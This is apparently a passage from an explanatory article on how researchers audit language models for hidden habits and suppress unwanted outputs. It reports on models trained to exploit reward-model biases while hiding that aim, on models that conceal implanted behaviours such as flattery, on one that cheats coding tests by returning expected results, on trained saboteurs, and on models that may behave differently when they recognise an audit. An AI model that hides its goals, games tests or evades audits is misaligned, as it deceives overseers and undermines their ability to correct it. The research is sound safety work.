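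But the heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential examples. They also kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples for part of the period. So the most influential examples affected how quickly the heads formed, but no small set of examples was necessary for them to form.

The method also ignores any influence that reaches a head through earlier parts of the network. Chen and colleagues inspected the top examples for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but didn't retrain those models. Induction heads help with almost any repetitive text, so knowing how they formed doesn't explain a particular habit. To trace the goblins this way, a developer would first have to find the parts of the network responsible for them.

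### A game with a known answer

Nobody can say how often investigations like these reach the wrong conclusion, because the true cause is usually unknown. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a cause and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was trained in two stages. It first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that developers use in training, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Post-training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, a team had to discover that the model's many odd behaviours had one underlying aim, to exploit the errors of reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri,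 Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers had AI agents play it instead. An agent with access to the training data and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and often fixated on its early ideas. When they ran many agents and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated the results.

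These successes relied heavily on the training data. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features much as a transcoder does. It helped agents when it had been trained on text that included the documents about the invented study, but agents using an autoencoder trained on other text failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

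They therefore tested agents that had no access to the training data. The table compares the results with the earlier ones, although the two studies used different agents.

| Agent | Training data | Interpretability tools | Found the hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, 2025 | yes | yes | 13% |
| Many agents, findings pooled, 2025 | yes | yes | 42% |
| Single agent, 2026 | no | natural language autoencoder | 12–15% |
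| Single agent, 2026 | no | others or none | under 3% |

In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations in which this was a known bias of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not train the autoencoder on the invented documents, but they started from a copy of the audited model, which had learned from them.

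The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents tended to assume that the problem came from post-training, so those with access to post-training data mostly searched there and missed the invented study.

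### Benchmarks of hidden behaviours

Testing a method on a single model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents, and then trained the model in one of two ways not to admit to it. An agent had ten guesses per run at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It didn't have to find the behaviour's origin, but a developer has to notice a behaviour before tracing its cause.

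The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool had a second model write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text without the chat format. The agent succeeded more than 80% of the time when it used this tool on models trained on documents. This may be because a model continuing plain text writes something like the documents it learned from.

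Tools that read or altered activations did worse overall. They helped with some of the models trained on documents, but they reduced success by three to four percentage points on average with models that had the more effective training against confessing. On the hardest models, which combined that training with example conversations, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

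Sometimes a tool found useful evidence but the agents didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of a model known behaviours, then trained one small set of added weights, called an adapter, that makes a copy describe its own behaviour. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the improvement may be very small.

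The adapter also worked on an open copy of the model from the auditing game. The model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and only 2 without it. However, none of the answers mentioned an aim of scoring well with reward models. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter can reveal many of a model's behaviours without revealing their common cause.

Auditors may fail on some AuditBench models because those models rarely show the behaviour the auditors are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models before using them in experiments. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B did. Only seven of the 13 passed.

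### Habits that nobody planted

Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a program that looks for unexpected behaviour in answers to prompts, most of them from real users, and then edits the prompts to find what triggers it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated a random-number function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

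The researchers then tested whether an agent could predict the effects of such edits better if it could read the model's activations. They tried three tools that had helped in auditing games, including natural language autoencoders, and none improved the predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

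This result concerns causes in the prompt, so it doesn't contradict the language case, where the descriptions suggested a hypothesis and the researchers looked for confirmation in the training data. But the result does show that a tool can do well in auditing games and still not help explain behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

Developers also rely on audits to decide whether a model is safe to use. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's methods on five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was a much easier test than auditing the hardest AuditBench models.

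Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

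Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The low success rates on the hardest AuditBench models give some independent support to their doubts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, a model might behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use, and auditors could miss a habit that users would see.

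## Predicting how to suppress an output

Developers usually investigate a habit because they want to stop it. Suppression means making an output, or a class of outputs, stop or become rare. A claim such as "we can stop the model talking about goblins" is too vague to test, because it leaves five things open:

1. Which outputs should stop? It could be the word "goblin" or every odd creature in a metaphor.
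2. On which prompts should they stop? Someone asking about a fantasy game may want goblins.
3. What change will stop them?
4. What will that change do to the model's other behaviour?
5. Will the effect last if someone trains the model further?

A program that deletes "goblin" from every reply suppresses the word completely. It does nothing about gremlins, and it ruins answers about folklore.

A developer can also find a change that works by trial and error. Suppose a developer ablates 100 features one at a time, and only the 63rd ablation stops the output. The developer can now suppress the output but may not know why the ablation works. Naming that feature in advance would have been much better evidence of understanding, because a random guess had a 1% chance of being right. Some predictions are too easy to be evidence of understanding the model. Anyone who understands a program that deletes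 "goblin" from the model's output can predict that it will keep the word from users.

### The means of suppression

| Means | What it changes | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt | How to describe the unwanted output |
| Output filter | The text that reaches the user | How to recognise the unwanted output |
| Removing data and retraining | The training text, and through it the weights | Which data taught the behaviour |
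| Fine-tuning | The weights, through new examples or rewards | What the model should do instead |
| Unlearning | The weights, through training against chosen material | Examples of what to remove and what to keep |
| Editing weights | A few chosen weights | Which weights to change, and how |
| Steering or ablation | The activations while the model runs | Which activations matter on the prompts in question |

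Instructions and output filters don't change the model's weights, so its tendency to produce the output remains. OpenAI published a command that deletes the lines about goblins from the model's instructions, for Codex users who want "to let the creatures run free". A filter checks each reply before the user sees it, and either blocks it or has the model generate another. It works only as well as it distinguishes unwanted replies from acceptable ones.

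Retraining a model without the responsible data removes a cause of the behaviour but takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning takes less. The developer trains the model on better answers to the prompts that caused trouble, or rewards it for avoiding the unwanted output. However, this may remove little of the model's underlying ability to produce that output. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves.

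Unlearning methods are designed to go further. One of them, circuit breaking, trains the model on both unwanted material and ordinary text. It pushes the activations on the unwanted material in directions unrelated to the original ones, which is meant to disrupt the processing, while keeping the activations on ordinary text as they were.

Steering adds a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

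*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + α*v*

Developers can try to suppress an output by steering with a negative α, which pushes against whatever the direction represents, or by ablating a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an ablation that stops a behaviour suggests the feature was necessary on the prompts tested, while steering that produces a behaviour suggests the direction is sufficient in that context. Steering and ablation can both push activations outside their normal range, so researchers should compare their effects with those of other changes of similar size.

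### Stopping an output without understanding it

The instruction about goblins shows that a developer may need to know little about an output's cause in order to suppress it. OpenAI had traced the habit to a reward by the time it released GPT-5.5, but anyone who had noticed the goblins could have written the instruction without knowing about the reward.

Simple instructions are also hard to beat. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared them with steering and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply. Scores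 of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text that contains the concept higher than one that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Adding the concept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
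| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for adding it. Choosing autoencoder features that detect the concept better did not improve steering. So researchers can be very good at reading a concept from a model's activations without knowing how to control it.

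The benchmark tests adding a concept, and suppressing one may be easier or harder. It also measures success after trial and error, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and kept the one that worked best on half of the instructions. Some of the poor results for sparse autoencoders come from bad labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if researchers use labelled examples to select and name them.

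### When other parts take over

Someone can also correctly identify a part of the network that produces an answer, remove it, and get the same answer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how this happens in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of how much a layer matters:

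- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the answer.
- The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output from other prompts and let the later layers respond.

If later layers relied on the missing output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. If a middle layer added 5 points to the score of "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 1.5.

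Earlier researchers had suspected that such back-up pathways come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. But this model's developers had not used dropout, so its back-up pathways must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues examined only whole layers and left open whether single features also have back-ups.

More recent work suggests that layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

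They then varied the strength of one layer's contribution. The next layer opposed the contribution more when they doubled it, and sometimes added part of it back when they removed it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this could explain why steering sometimes requires up to ten times a feature's highest normal value, although they didn't test that directly. Removing or doubling a contribution also puts the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

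To predict whether an ablation will suppress an output, a researcher has to know which part normally produces the output and which back-ups can take over if that part is removed. Removing parts in combination can reveal the back-ups, as Chen, Jin and colleagues found with connections in GPT-2.

### Knowing where a fact is stored

Editing weights seems to require knowing where a model stores the relevant fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate each fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

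1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.1%.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

They then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in an MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

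Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing found the fact, so locating a fact did not show where to edit it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where people normally use ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across all these combinations of method and goal, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

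Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing which activations carry a fact during a run is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights can override it. An edit at one layer may override information that builds up at several others. Their study covers short factual prompts and older models, so it doesn't show that knowing a mechanism never helps. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" did predict the effect of swapping the state features, but it described what the activations represented and how later steps used them, not just where they were.

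### Leaving material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether it is harder to teach a model something it never learned than to restore something it learned and then had suppressed. They wanted models to lack biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm, and they measured that knowledge with exam questions on related but harmless topics. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

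The simplest filter removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A second version used a small classifier to put back harmless documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop.

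At first, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, models with circuit breaking quickly recovered much of the knowledge, while the filtered models didn't change. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, over ten times as long as earlier post-training safeguards. The models with circuit breaking most likely recovered because much of the knowledge was still in their weights, where further training could make it usable again.

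Filtering required knowing which documents taught the subject, but not the network's internal steps. A list of technical terms works well for finding documents about biology, but would probably work poorly for finding whatever teaches a model to flatter its users, because flattery has no distinctive vocabulary. The filter was also deliberately broad. Narrow deletion can fail, and often did when Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed only exact copies of memorised passages.

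The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped in that case because it made models worse at using such text. The two methods together resisted more of the tests than either alone, but not all of them.

O'Brien and colleagues correctly predicted that keeping knowledge out of pretraining would make it harder to bring back. They also predicted that teaching the models false information about the subject would help further. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors and added the results to the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Only their first prediction held, so they understood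 the effect of leaving data out better than the effect of adding false data.

### Subtracting a trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that stand for character traits such as sycophancy. A program starts from a description of the trait and gets the model to write some responses that show it and some that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

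*v* = average with the trait − average without it

Developers can subtract this vector while the model writes. If they expect fine-tuning data to teach a bad trait, they can also use preventative steering, which means adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction.

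Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else the method changes. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), which raised the trait's score to 89–100%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with preventative steering at different strengths. At the highest strength, the sycophancy score fell to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% and 76% in two Qwen models.

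For hallucination, the side effect was much larger than the intended effect. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Compliance without steering | Compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

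Most developers would welcome this side effect, but one who thought the vector represented only hallucination would not have predicted it. Tests of general knowledge wouldn't have revealed it either, since scores moved by at most 2.1 points for a Qwen model, and by less than five points for Llama, as steering strength varied within any one series. Part of the explanation may be that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and steering counteracted this.

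The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and less consistent. On Qwen2.5 14B, compliance on HarmBench was 48% both before and after steering, but compliance with unsafe prompts in another test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the original models generated text, without fine-tuning. The trait scores fell below 6% in every case. But in Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength reduced the coherence score to 40%. The original models showed much less of the traits to begin with, so these results don't show that subtraction works better than preventative steering.

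It is less clear how long such effects last. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of many traits in open models, found that some traits resist steering, but it leaves open whether its results would hold after fine-tuning. A low trait score also doesn't show that the cause is gone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that steering may suppress visible behavior without changing the underlying computation.

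### Predicted and actual effects

Few experiments compare a prediction made before an intervention with what the intervention then does. One of the best is by Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Researchers usually choose features to ablate by looking for ones that tend to be active when the behaviour occurs. Guo and colleagues compared this with a prediction based on the gradient:

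predicted change in output ≈ change in activation × gradient of the output

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and the logarithm of an answer's probability falls by 0.05 for each unit of that activation. Ablating the feature changes its activation by −4, so the predicted change in the logarithm is −4 × −0.05 = 0.2. Ablation would therefore make the answer about 22% more probable instead of suppressing it.

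Something similar happened in Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a standard selection method ranked first hardly changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The gradient predicted both results closely.

When ablating a single feature changed the answer's score, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases across four pairings of a model with a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe was right in only 17–35%. The probe read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions.

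Gradients aren't always this reliable. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used them to predict the effects of replacing parts of a small transformer with their average activations. Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to +0.59. Integrated gradients give better predictions, but completeness guarantees that the result equals the true effect, apart from rounding, so a match is not evidence that anyone understands the network.

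This is a problem for gradient predictions in general. A program can calculate them for every feature without anyone knowing what the features mean or why they matter. That makes them an easy way to choose an intervention, much like running the experiment. A prediction is better evidence of understanding when it comes from a general account and is correct about a case that nobody has computed.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) comes closer to such a prediction. Billa proposes that steering works when the model already represents a concept in a form that its final scoring step can use. To test for this, Billa applied the final step to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the right answer already ranked first. For questions about continents, it did in up to 70% of cases, and steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer by 77 percentage points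 in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about odd and even numbers, the rate was below 5%, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point.

Across 24 sets of questions with the same structure, the rank correlation between the measure and the effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Measurements on a small Qwen model also predicted the effects in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. However, on five sets of questions that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance, and requests to a chatbot vary far more than these sets do.

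Other predictors are weaker. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) find that steering tends to work better when the activations for examples with and without a behaviour are clearly separate. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly they would have to steer a feature to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. Features with many similar neighbours tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the best case and about −0.2 to −0.3 in Llama. Counting similar neighbours helped to rank the features but was of little use for predicting the strength needed.

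Billa tested raising the probability of an answer, and Khan and colleagues tested only increases in refusals. Guo and colleagues tested removing features, but they measured the score of a given answer, not whether a behaviour stopped in ordinary use. None of them predicted all five parts of a suppression claim.

The goblins would be a good case for a full test. OpenAI has removed the suspected causes, so before training its next model, it could forecast how often that model will mention goblins in Codex without the instruction. It could also forecast that stories about goblins will be as good as before, and that the habit won't return after later fine-tuning.
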